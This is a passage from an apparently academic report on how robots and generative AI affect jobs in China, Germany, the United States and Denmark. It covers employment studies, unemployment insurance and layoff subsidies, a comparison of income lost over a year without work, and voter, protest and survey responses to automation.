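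In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied the same method to data from 402 German regions for 1994 to 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but other sectors gained about 2.0, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Total employment did not change noticeably. The margins of error are wide. By the more cautious of their two methods for calculating them, neither the manufacturing loss nor the service gain is clearly different from zero once all controls are included. The evidence that total employment did not fall much is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the manufacturing loss or the service gain.

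In Germany, people who already had factory jobs became more likely to stay with their employer where exposure to robots was high. Their plants moved them into new tasks that were less routine and often better paid. Those who had to leave their employer lost earnings that they did not easily recover. As a result, average earnings hardly changed, but robots widened the gap between people who had started in similar jobs. Schooling made little difference, unlike in China.

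Most of the adjustment in Germany fell on people who had not yet started work. Factories created fewer openings, so more young people began their careers in services. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls this "occupational closure for a new generation". That may be too gloomy, because young people in exposed regions also chose university over vocational training more often, and Dauth and colleagues think they may have gained in the long run. But counts of dismissals would not include an 18-year-old who wanted a job at the local car plant and never got one.

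### Do institutions explain the differences?

German institutions plausibly explain why established workers kept their jobs. An employer that has to negotiate with a works council, and pay more to dismiss long-serving staff, has good reason to retrain them and save money by hiring fewer newcomers. Dauth and colleagues also give high dismissal costs as a likely reason. They come closest to a direct test by comparing German regions, where they found that robots displaced workers mainly where unions were weaker. But regions with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as having larger plants with more vacancies to move people into.

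Chinese law also makes it more expensive to dismiss people with long service, and the Labour Contract Law was in force throughout the household survey. Older Chinese workers nevertheless lost the most jobs, so severance rules were apparently not enough to protect them. Perhaps many of them had not been with their employer for long (the study does not separate workers by time in the job), or perhaps employers ignored the rules. Older workers also tend to have less schooling, which may explain some of the losses. This comparison suggests that a formal right to severance protects workers much less than a works council that can insist on it.

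The car industry may matter as much as the law. In Germany, the gains in service jobs came mainly from robots in car production, and German car makers export heavily. Robots create local work when they help a factory win foreign customers, but they might not if the factory sells only in its home market. Germany may therefore have kept some jobs by taking work from people in other countries.

The contrast between Germany and the United States also depends on how researchers measure automation. *The effects of automation on worker wages* (Madon, 2025) describes work by Mann and Püttmann, who counted automation patents instead of robots. They found that American manufacturing lost jobs but services gained more than manufacturing lost. This resembles the German result, even though the two countries have very different labour law. Patents cover software and many kinds of machine, so robots could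 still be worse for American workers than automation in general.

Results from the rest of Europe do not closely track differences in labour market institutions either. Researchers in the European project Technequality studied France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, and found that job gains in other sectors seemed to offset the losses in most of them. But the Scandinavian countries adjusted differently from one another despite similar labour market institutions. *Does robotization affect job quality?* reports no significant effect of robots on employment across European regions between 1995 and 2005. If strong worker protection were necessary to avoid a net loss of jobs, one would expect clearer differences among these countries.

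*Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that robots worsened the physical and mental health of manufacturing workers, and that restrictions tied to household registration increased the harm. This is reasonable evidence that registration affects which workers automation harms, but it doesn't establish that migrants lost more jobs.

The length of the studies could also explain part of the difference. The Chinese household survey covers six years, while the German data cover twenty, which is long enough for service firms to expand. Total employment in Chinese cities did not clearly fall over sixteen years either. We also cannot rank the countries by the size of the damage, because the Chinese estimates are per standard deviation and the others are per robot. A proper test of institutions, let alone of elections, would follow workers in several countries of each political type over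 the same years and measure exposure the same way.

### Generative AI and first jobs

Generative AI affects office work more than factory work, so the robot studies are a poor guide to which occupations it will affect, though they may better indicate which age groups will be affected first. If employers again find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, young workers will lose out first.

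Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found signs of this in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

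Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of 285,000 American firms. They treated a firm as an adopter once it advertised for staff to introduce generative AI. Junior employment then fell at these firms compared with others, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked the answers to official records. They found that chatbots had not noticeably changed earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and they ruled out average effects of more than about 1 percent. Flexicurity might be part of the reason, but the study mostly follows people who already had jobs, while the American losses were among people looking for work.

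None of these three studies can establish that AI reduced jobs for young people. Interest rates rose in 2022, just before chatbots became popular, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers. The payroll study measures which occupations AI could affect, not which employers used it. Firms that advertise for AI staff may have been changing in other ways. The data end in 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the missing junior jobs will return or whether other work will replace them, as service jobs did in Germany.

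Evidence on AI and jobs in China is less direct. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025) summarises several Chinese studies, most of which found that digital technology favours skilled workers. A manufacturing study by Huo and colleagues suggests that AI first reduces employment and later raises it, with low-skilled workers losing most. Because these studies cover AI in factories and digital technology generally, they provide little evidence of how AI affects graduates looking for a first office job. China's high youth unemployment isn't clear evidence of an AI effect either, because weak demand would also raise it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to track young people's hiring by occupation and employer, as the American studies do, and compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not.

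## Who pays when a job disappears

Giuntella and colleagues found that Chinese families borrowed more where robots spread, which suggests that insurance and severance did not cover all of their losses. Researchers can use insurance and budget records to roughly estimate the uncovered part and to compare a Chinese worker with an American, a German and a Dane who have lost the same kind of job.

### Unemployment insurance in China

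Chinese employers and employees together pay about 1 percent of wages into an unemployment insurance fund. To draw benefits, a worker must have contributed for at least a year, lost the job involuntarily and registered as a jobseeker. Benefits last up to 12 months for people with less than five years of contributions and up to 24 months for those with ten or more. The amount hardly depends on the worker's previous wage. Local governments usually set it above the minimum living allowance and below the minimum wage.

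The scheme covered 249.18 million people at the end of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. A year earlier it covered about 246 million, or 52 percent of the 473.45 million people the bureau counted as working in towns and cities.

In China, far fewer people collect unemployment benefits than are insured. Xinhua's *China's unemployment insurance covers 245 mln people* (2024) reports that 3.52 million people were receiving benefits at the end of 2023, when the average payment was 1,814 yuan a month. The official jobless rate implies that about 25 million city residents were out of work, so roughly one in seven received benefits. Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Slips Into Deficit as Jobless Claims Rise* (2026) cites Li Lei of Yunnan University, who puts the share at 14.4 percent, compared with 40 to 70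 percent in developed countries.

Many unemployed workers never had unemployment insurance. Others resigned, which disqualifies them, or gave up on a claims process that Mao Yufei, a labour scholar in Beijing, calls cumbersome. An employer that talks someone into resigning therefore avoids severance and leaves the worker without unemployment benefits.

China's unemployment insurance scheme helped few of the people who lost work early in the pandemic. In the first quarter of 2020, tens of millions of people were out of work or on furlough, but the number drawing benefits rose by only 20,000, according to *COVID-19 and China's social safety net (I)* (2020). The government then added a temporary subsidy for insured people who did not qualify for regular benefits. The subsidy reached 4.26 million newly unemployed workers in 2021, according to the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security's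 *2021年度人力资源和社会保障事业发展统计公报* (2022). Counts of regular recipients therefore understate how many people got some help that year.

In 2025 the fund paid 161.6 billion yuan in benefits and health insurance contributions for unemployed people, 34.2 percent more than in 2024, according to Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026). If cash benefits made up the same share of this spending as in 2024, and the average payment was still close to 1,800 yuan, the fund would have supported 5 to 6 million people at any one time, about a fifth of the urban unemployed. The 14.4 percent figure is therefore probably out of date.

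The fund ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan in 2025. Its reserve of 321.3 billion yuan at the end of 2023 could cover deficits of that size for decades, but a wave of AI layoffs would use it up much faster.

### Migrants and flexible workers

China had 301.15 million migrant workers in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's surveyed urban unemployment rate at 5.2 pct in 2025* (2026). They have a rural household registration, or hukou, but work outside farming, often in a distant city. In 2017, about 49 million migrant workers, or 17 percent, had unemployment insurance. The 1999 national regulation gave rural contract workers a single payment instead of monthly benefits, although many provinces have since put them on the same terms as city residents.

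The hukou now matters less when claiming unemployment benefits than it used to. In 2018 the State Council allowed unemployed people to register and seek help where they live instead of where their hukou is. The larger obstacle is that employers who never gave a migrant a written contract have seldom paid insurance premiums either, and only about 35 percent of migrants had a contract in 2016.

A migrant without insurance can apply for the means-tested minimum living allowance, but generally only where they are registered. At the end of 2025 it supported 33.40 million rural residents but only 5.95 million urban ones. So when a factory in Guangdong automates a migrant's job, any cost to public budgets tends to fall on the migrant's home county.

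The provincial figures fit this pattern. Beijing and Gansu, a poor inland province, have roughly similar populations. At the end of 2024, however, Beijing had 278,553 people on unemployment benefit and Gansu had 19,540, according to CEIC's *China Social Insurance*. Gansu has fewer formal jobs to lose, which explains some of the gap. But neither figure includes people who lose work on the coast and go home to Gansu without insurance.

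Official unemployment rates can make migrants look safer than they are. In December 2025 the rate for migrants was 4.7 percent, against 5.3 percent for locally registered workers. Someone with no benefits has to take the next job, whatever it pays, or leave the city and drop out of the count. Even so, the rate for migrants from farming areas had reached 5.7 percent by spring 2026, the highest in three years.

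Flexible employment overlaps with migration. It covers self-employed, part-time and platform workers who have no regular employer. Officials put their number at 200 million, but Mangmang's *站在2025回头望*, an article in a Chinese-language magazine, traces that figure to around 2020, and nobody has updated it since. The article quotes a social media user who had been out of work for nearly a year without benefits and wondered whether the statistics included people like them.

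Insurance for flexible workers has grown mainly where it is easiest to tie to a single order or trip. Li (2026) reports in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* that a pilot work-injury scheme now covers 25.1 million gig workers. Insuring couriers against unemployment is harder because someone has to decide when a person who can log in to an app at any time counts as unemployed. Experts cited by Caixin propose collecting a small contribution from each order, which would fund benefits but not settle who counts as unemployed.

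### Refunds to employers who avoid layoffs

China also spends unemployment insurance money on preventing layoffs. Under the 2018 rules, local governments could return half of the previous year's unemployment premiums to firms that had laid off few or no staff. In 2019, firms in temporary difficulty could get much more, for example six months of local unemployment benefit for every insured employee. At the 2023 benefit level, that would be about 10,900 yuan per worker, or roughly two months of income for the average migrant worker, who earns 5,075 yuan a month.

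The ordinary refund is much smaller. During the pandemic, regions with enough reserves could raise it for small and medium-sized firms from 60 to 90 percent of premiums, Huanqiu reported. In April 2025 the labour ministry set the refund at up to 30 percent for large firms and 60 percent for smaller ones. Three months later the government raised these ceilings to 50 and 90 percent (Husna, *China Boosts Job Support*, 2025). The refunds now run until the end of 2026, along with a subsidy for firms that hire recent graduates or unemployed people aged 16 to 24 (Xinhua, *China extends unemployment insurance policies to stabilize employment*, 2026).

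Suppose a large company has 1,000 employees who each earn 5,075 yuan a month. Premiums of 1 percent come to 609 yuan per worker a year, so a 30 percent refund is worth about 183,000 yuan, the annual pay of three workers. To qualify under the April 2025 terms, the company must keep its layoff rate within the previous year's national unemployment target of about 5.5 percent, so it could dismiss 55 people and still qualify. If it dismissed 60, it would lose the refund but save 3.65 million yuan a year in wages. The refund is therefore too small to deter a company from buying a worthwhile machine, and a company that cuts jobs by leaving vacant posts unfilled can probably automate and still receive it.

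The refunds may help a small firm through a bad month, but most of them probably go to firms that had no plans to cut staff. In 2024 China paid 38.6 billion yuan to 6.65 million enterprises to keep or add jobs, or about 5,800 yuan each, according to *12.56 million new urban jobs! China maintains stable employment in 2024* (Jia, 2025). Stephen G. cites a 2023 study in which government subsidies were associated with higher employment in the year firms received them, but the gains reversed a year later.

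In 2025, refunds totalled 33.6 billion yuan, while a general cut in premium rates saved employers 187.2 billion. The cut applies whether or not a firm lays anyone off. It was worth more than the fund's total spending on unemployed people that year, and about twenty times the fund's deficit. Lower premiums do make labour slightly cheaper compared with machines, by about 750 yuan per insured worker a year, or a little over 1 percent of a migrant's average pay. If the government had collected the money, it could have doubled benefits.

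### State jobs and the coal precedent

State-owned firms and public bodies can also absorb people private employers do not want. Some regions require at least half of state firms' new recruits to be recent graduates. Helen Qiao, an economist at Bank of America, expects this to protect Chinese graduates from AI better than American ones. But the protection may not last. An internet user quoted by Stephen G. wrote that their company has to hire hundreds of graduates it does not need every year, and that most leave or lose their jobs after a year.

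Local governments, which fund most public services, are short of money to pay unneeded staff. National budget revenue also fell by 1.7 percent in 2025, while spending rose by 1 percent. Stephen G. reports that local civil servants used to be promised at least six months' wages a year, and perhaps eight, but are now promised three, and perhaps six. Where this happens, existing public employees are in effect paying for the jobs of new ones.

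China was much more generous when it closed coal mines between 2016 and 2020. The central government committed 100 billion yuan to resettle an estimated 1.3 million coal workers and 500,000 steelworkers, an average of about 56,000 yuan per worker. It also expected local governments to contribute similar sums.

In Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, state firms used the central government's money for early retirement, severance and overdue wages. The city also attracted chemical plants, which employed more people than coal by 2020. Nobody reported petitions by former miners. Miners were easy to identify, worked for state firms and lived close together, so they could have caused serious trouble there. Selectorate theory and the government's fear of sudden unrest both give reason to expect that such workers get more than scattered migrants.

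Paying 77,000 yuan to each of 10 million workers displaced by AI would cost 770 billion yuan. That is more than three times the unemployment insurance fund's total spending in 2025, but less than 3 percent of general public spending that year. China could afford this as a one-off programme. However, local governments would struggle to match it, and job losses from AI will not be confined to a few towns where a new chemical plant could employ the displaced workers.

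Several Chinese proposals would charge employers instead. Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation suggested extra taxes of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFlytek, proposed special insurance against job loss from AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. Zheng Gongcheng, president of the China Association of Social Security, wants to explore a levy on the productivity gains from robots, according to *Experts warn of social security challenges in age of automation* (Chen, 2025). Zheng argues that a factory that replaces 100 workers also stops paying contributions for them. The lost unemployment insurance premiums would be only about 61,000 yuan a year, while a year's benefits for those workers could cost 2.2 million yuan. The missing contributions matter more for pensions and health care.

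### Insurance in three democracies

In the United States, only a minority of unemployed people receive unemployment benefits at any given time. The U.S. Department of Labor counted 5.3 million people who received regular benefits in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.7 million Americans who were unemployed at some point in 2024, though many of them only briefly (*14.7 million people unemployed at some point in 2024*, 2026). In April 2026, about 1.8 million people were claiming benefits in a given week, roughly a quarter of the unemployed. This share is well below the 40 to 70 percent that Li Lei gives for developed countries and not far above the estimate of one fifth for China.

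The average American unemployment payment was $480.62 a week in the year to March 2026, and 39.8 percent of recipients used up their entitlement before they found work. Almost all the money comes from payroll taxes on employers, and states charge employers a higher rate after they lay people off. China instead pays firms a little for avoiding layoffs.

China and the United States spend similar amounts per unemployed person relative to wages. China's 161.6 billion yuan a year, divided among about 26 million urban unemployed, is around 520 yuan a month, or 10 percent of a migrant's average income. The American $34.4 billion, divided among about 7 million unemployed, is around $400 a month, or 8 percent of a wage of $5,000. The Chinese sum includes health contributions, and many insured city workers earn more than migrants, so either country could be spending more relative to wages. JILPT's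 *Number of persons receiving unemployment benefit* (2026), a table from Japan's institute for labour policy, warns that national figures should be compared with great care because eligibility and duration differ.

German unemployment insurance pays 60 percent of a worker's previous take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. Payments normally last a year, or up to two years for older workers. Only about a third of the unemployed, roughly one million people, receive them. Most of the others get means-tested support funded by taxes, so Germans who lose or lack insurance are seldom left with nothing.

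Germany's other main policy is short-time work, in which the state pays part of the wage for hours not worked so that firms keep their staff. If a company halves someone's hours, it pays half the wage and the employment agency replaces 60 percent of the lost take-home pay. The worker keeps the job and about 80 percent of their usual income. About 6 million people were on short-time work in April 2020, weeks after China's benefit rolls had grown by 20,000.

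Ordinary short-time work does not cover jobs that are gone for good, because the company has to show that the shortage of work is temporary. Germany has two versions for permanent change. A worker can move to a transfer company for up to 12 months and draw the same 60 or 67 percent while looking for a new job. Since 2024 the agency has also paid this rate to employees who retrain for other work with the same employer, if structural change affects enough of the staff and the company pays for the course. Both resemble China's unemployment buffer period, except that German law determines who pays.

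Denmark's unemployment insurance funds replace 90 percent of earnings up to a ceiling. In 2025 the ceiling was about 21,100 kroner a month before tax, or about half of a typical full-time wage.

### Twelve months without work

The example used here is a single, childless worker who is lawfully laid off because of a machine after five years with one employer, and who finds no work for twelve months after any notice period. In the American case, the worker lives in California, where unemployment benefits are capped at $450 a week and last at most 26 weeks.

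China publishes average wages but no median, so both Chinese workers are assumed to earn the average migrant wage of 5,075 yuan a month. The other gross monthly wages, $5,000, €4,000 and 42,000 kroner, are round figures near the national or state median. In the table, take-home pay is an estimate of pay after tax and contributions, Chinese benefits are the 2023 average, and percentages are shares of a year's usual take-home pay.

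| Worker | Usual take-home pay in a year | Benefits | Severance required by law | Left to worker and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese city employee with insurance | 54,500 yuan | 21,800 yuan (40%) | 25,400 yuan (47%) | 13% |
| Chinese migrant without insurance or a contract | 60,900 yuan | None | None in practice | 100% |
| Californian | $48,000 | $11,700 (24%) | None | 76% |
| German | €31,200 | €18,700 (60%) | None | 40% |
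| Dane | 324,000 kroner | 179,000 kroner (55%) | None | 45% |

The insured Chinese employee fares best, but more than half of the support comes from the employer. If the employer does not pay and the worker does not sue, the family's share of the lost income rises from 13 to 60 percent. If the worker has one year's service instead of five, the family's share is about 51 percent even when the employer obeys the law. The migrant could also claim severance, which would cover 42 percent of the lost income, after proving that the job existed.

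In California, the employer pays nothing directly but finances the benefits through payroll taxes, and its tax rate may rise after the layoff. The German worker's benefits come from an insurance fund that employers and employees finance equally, and a works council could secure a severance payment as well. In Denmark, the 55 percent comes from members' contributions and taxes. That figure excludes a supplement that people with a steady work record can get for the first three months.

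In every country, taxpayers lose more than the table shows, because people who are out of work pay less tax. The Chinese and German funds pay the health insurance contributions of people on benefits, while an American who was insured through an employer has to buy new cover or qualify for a public programme.

A twelve-month comparison favours countries where benefits last longer. Over the first six months, the Californian would keep almost half of their usual income. In a second year without work, the Dane would still get benefits, and the Chinese employee could get them for another six months. The German, unless older, would move to means-tested support. Benefits can last even longer for older workers in China. In Beijing, someone within a year of retirement can draw them until they retire, as long as they keep looking for work (Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau,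 2025). But this does not help the people in their late forties and early fifties who accounted for many of the job losses in the Chinese robot study.

AI may displace people who earn well above the median, and most of these schemes protect them much less. At twice the median wage, benefits would replace about 20 percent of take-home pay for an insured employee in China, 14 percent in California and 30 percent in Denmark, because payments in all three places are flat or capped. In Germany, benefits would still replace close to 60 percent, because the scheme insures wages up to about €8,000 a month.

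## Votes, protests and surveys

A Californian who loses a job to a machine can vote against the government, while an uninsured Chinese migrant, who bears the whole loss, can only complain, protest or go home. In both countries, their anger can change automation policy only if people in power notice it and connect it with machines. Election results in places with many robots suggest that voters there react to automation. However, their votes rarely come with a demand about automation, so elected politicians can satisfy them with tariffs or border controls without changing automation policy.

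### Robots and the radical vote

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) examines whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American presidential election. Across 3,108 counties, it compares the growth in each area's robot exposure from 2011 to 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016. In a county at the 75th percentile of exposure growth, the Republican share rose by 1.3 percentage points more than in a county at the 25th. The average rise was 5.9 points.

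Part of that gap reflects other differences between the counties, such as education. When Frey and colleagues adjusted for these and compared only counties within the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points. It was about 0.9 points when they used an instrumental variable based on where industries were located in 1980.

With this last estimate, they calculated how the election would have gone if exposure to robots had hardly grown. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton, giving her the presidency with 278 electoral votes. But she would have carried Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote, so if the true effect of robots were a few percent smaller, Trump would still have won the state and the election.

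The estimate is also uncertain. The 1980 instrument still relies on robot adoption by American industries, so anything else that happened to those industries nationwide could distort the estimate. A second instrument avoids this problem by using European robot adoption, but in the strictest comparison it hardly predicts American exposure, and the result is too imprecise to be useful. The study is reasonable evidence that robots moved votes towards Trump, but weak evidence that they decided the election.

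County results also can't show who changed sides. A shopkeeper may have switched parties because the town was declining, while the welder who lost his job didn't vote. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore studied individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations a person of a given background would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. Using past occupations matters because a welder who now drives a van would otherwise be counted as safe from robots.

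People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary from Bocconi University. This is a large effect, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The result held after adjusting for nativism, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. But exposure depends partly on personal characteristics such as education, so the estimate may still partly reflect other reasons why less educated voters moved to the right.

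### Why the blame falls on trade and immigration

Radical-right parties have campaigned mainly against immigration and, in some countries, against trade. In the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, only three of the 3,650 answers to an open question about the most important problem facing the country mentioned automation or technology (Wu 2021, *Misattributed blame?*).

Wu matched workers in the same survey to estimates of how likely computers were to take over their occupations. Workers at higher risk were more hostile to immigration and free trade agreements, even after adjusting for party, education, nationalism and how easily their jobs could move abroad. Workers in occupations with the maximum risk had about 60 percent higher odds of a more restrictive view on immigration, and 40 percent higher odds on trade, than workers in occupations with no risk.

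Politicians have reasons to encourage this, since foreigners are easier to blame than software, and a tariff or a border wall sounds like a simple remedy. Most voters also like technology. In a 2011 survey, only about 7 percent of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing it would be bad. In another survey, two thirds expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. People who don't expect to be replaced will look for another explanation when their work becomes insecure.

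Wu's evidence is a correlation, and "misattributed" may be too strong, because imports also eliminated American factory jobs. Voters may also know about automation and still prefer to act against imports. In a model by Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), economic nationalists are torn over automation, which eliminates factory jobs but makes the country more self-sufficient. They are united against imports, so a populist politician gains more by attacking those. Tariffs and unemployment insurance are also substitutes in the model, so voters who expect a tariff are less interested in better benefits.

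Parties have carried this pattern over to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found 5,317 about AI and work. Speakers proposed a response in many of these:

| Response to AI at work | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Promoting and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
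| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including unemployment insurance and basic income | 2.3% |

Radical-right parties, which gained votes where robots spread, talked about AI much as conservatives did. They mentioned its opportunities in most of their speeches on the subject and its threats to workers in only about a third. The radical left described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches and mostly wanted to regulate it. A displaced worker who votes for the radical right therefore strengthens a party that wants faster adoption. Trump's support for the dockworkers is one exception.

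A party's speeches may not match the laws it supports, and it may say little about compensation because existing insurance already provides some. Speeches on AI and work are also still rare, though by Chueri and Törnberg's figures they rose from about 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6 percent in early 2026. Singapore, a growth-based government with a parliament, was among the countries where they were most common.

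### What people want once they know

In three experimental studies in the United States, the political scientist Baobao Zhang found that telling people about automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or raise their support for policies that prepare workers for new technology (summary from the Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs. If voters blamed foreigners because they didn't know about automation, this information should have changed their views, so the results fit Chaudoin and Mangini's explanation better.

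For *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik had people read about layoffs with different causes. Support for import protection rose even among those who read that new technology had caused the layoffs. Respondents could choose no action, payments to the workers or trade protection, but not restrictions on the technology itself.

In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) asked workers in Spain about slowing technology down. Most thought new technology at work was good, and few wanted to slow it. Those who were worried wanted to slow it, but they showed little extra demand for compensation. This is roughly what Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model would predict if workers doubted that compensation would last.

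Other experiments have had more effect on opinion. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers, cites work by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation raised support for redistribution but hardly changed workers' plans to retrain. It also cites a study by Jeffrey in which how researchers described automation affected which policies people preferred. Zhang's null result may therefore depend on the wording and the policies offered.

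Warnings about advanced AI have not changed public opinion much so far. In March 2024 (ScienceBlog, *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*), Anil Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. The shorter timelines made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Most respondents also did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how little people trust forecasts than of what they would want if they expected to lose their jobs soon.

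A larger experiment by Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants knew little about AI and automation, were mostly pessimistic about the effect on jobs, and wanted the government to act. Yet AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in these countries. If the parties do not offer voters a choice between different policies, a government can learn little from pessimism alone about what to do.

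Compensation may also fail to replace part of what people lose. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. One in five workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120 percent of their pay. Only about a quarter valued work mainly for the money. Among the others, who cared more about purpose, community or status, those who expected AI to harm their industry had a particularly strong sense that politics was "rigged". This is a correlation, and people who already distrust politics may expect the worst from AI. But if the link is causal, even Denmark's generous benefits would not remove all of the anger.

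### Factory workers with little to lose

The best survey of Chinese workers' views on automation, *Little to Lose* by Wu and Sun, found little anger. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, they surveyed 2,445 production workers and more than 600 companies in 19 cities in Guangdong. They also interviewed managers and workers from 76 companies and visited 34 factories.

Among workers who had seen automation in their own unit, 63 percent said it had made the work less strenuous and 54 percent said it had made it less dangerous. Pay had risen for 28 percent of them and fallen for 7 percent. Only 2 percent of all the workers said they had been laid off or transferred because of technology in the past two years, but 47 percent thought machines could do their jobs within five to ten years.

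Migrants worried less about losing their jobs to robots than local workers did, although the law protects them less. Wu and Sun attribute this to exit options, meaning how easily a person could find something at least as good as their present job. A migrant's job often provides little beyond wages, so losing it hurts less than losing a job with full benefits. One worker, for example, paid 6,000 yuan a term to send a child to the cheapest private school because the city's public schools did not admit children without local registration. Migrants could also move to another city, fall back on land at home, or take up work such as food delivery or ride-hailing.

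Local workers are also more expensive to employ. In Shenzhen, employers had to pay 6 percent of a local worker's salary for medical insurance, but could buy a cheaper plan for a migrant for about 0.5 percent. This difference gives employers a reason to replace local workers first once a machine can do the work.

The difference between migrants and locals was modest, about as large as the effect of one more stage of education. Beliefs about finding a comparable job accounted for roughly 30 percent of it. The rest could come from land, family or any other difference between the two groups.

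People who feel little anxiety about automation can still lose a lot from it. Uninsured migrants have the largest uncovered losses but may complain the least. If officials judge harm by the complaints they receive, they will protect local workers first. Local workers are also less willing to leave the city, which makes them more likely to cause trouble for the government that subsidised the robots.

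The survey covers a period when jobs were plentiful. Nearly 90 percent of the companies reported labour shortages, and 87 percent said automation had led to no layoffs, though some did not replace people who left. Wu and Sun did not interview anyone who had already lost a job, which may be one reason why their findings look so much better than those of Giuntella and colleagues, whose household survey showed job losses. Automation is also reaching some of the jobs that workers could move into. Ride-hailing drivers now compete with robotaxis, and delivery robots are spreading.

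Office workers may have fewer alternatives at their old pay, but so far many seem to look for other work rather than protest. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, describe Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing. Fei's boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders, and two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Fei now makes short videos but does not yet earn a living from them. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that people who fear replacement are often eager to try businesses built on AI, and that hostility to AI seems far lower in China than elsewhere.

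### Comparing opinion across countries

International polls show that attitudes toward AI differ widely between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll from October, found that 64 percent of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought development was too slow.

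Most countries in Latin America hold competitive elections, so the pattern does not match the division between elected and unelected governments. Recent growth might explain more of it in Asia, where many people have seen new technology and higher incomes arrive together. The samples also differ, because Ipsos recruits online and its respondents in China and several poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. They probably include few migrant assembly-line workers.

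Most Americans already favoured limits on automation in 2017. Frey and colleagues cite a Pew survey from that year in which 58 percent wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, and 85 percent favoured restricting machines to dangerous work. Congress has not passed either kind of limit. People may support a restriction in a survey but care more about prices, immigration or abortion when they vote. China's State Council, which does not have to win elections, has told officials to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and where workers are scarce.

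Survey respondents in China may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many do. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as one supporting the party. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has revealed a view on it.

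Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 percent of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in the experiments. The gap is probably smaller for questions about robots, since a worker takes little risk by saying that a machine has made lifting easier, though criticising a government programme that replaces people with machines is riskier.

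Wu and Sun distributed their survey through a government bureau. They argue that the bureau, if anything, had a reason to exaggerate the harm to workers, yet the survey found little. But workers might still have avoided complaining on a form that came through officials and their employer. The survey's comparison of migrants with locals is more reliable than its measure of overall worry, because both groups answered under the same conditions.

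### Petitions, protests and policy insiders

Chinese officials respond to some complaints, especially when they fear that more people will join in. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments through their websites. About a third of the counties answered an ordinary request. Adding that people in the same situation might take collective action raised the response rate by around 10 percentage points, and threatening to report the county to higher officials raised it by around 8. Presenting the writer as a loyal party member made no clear difference.

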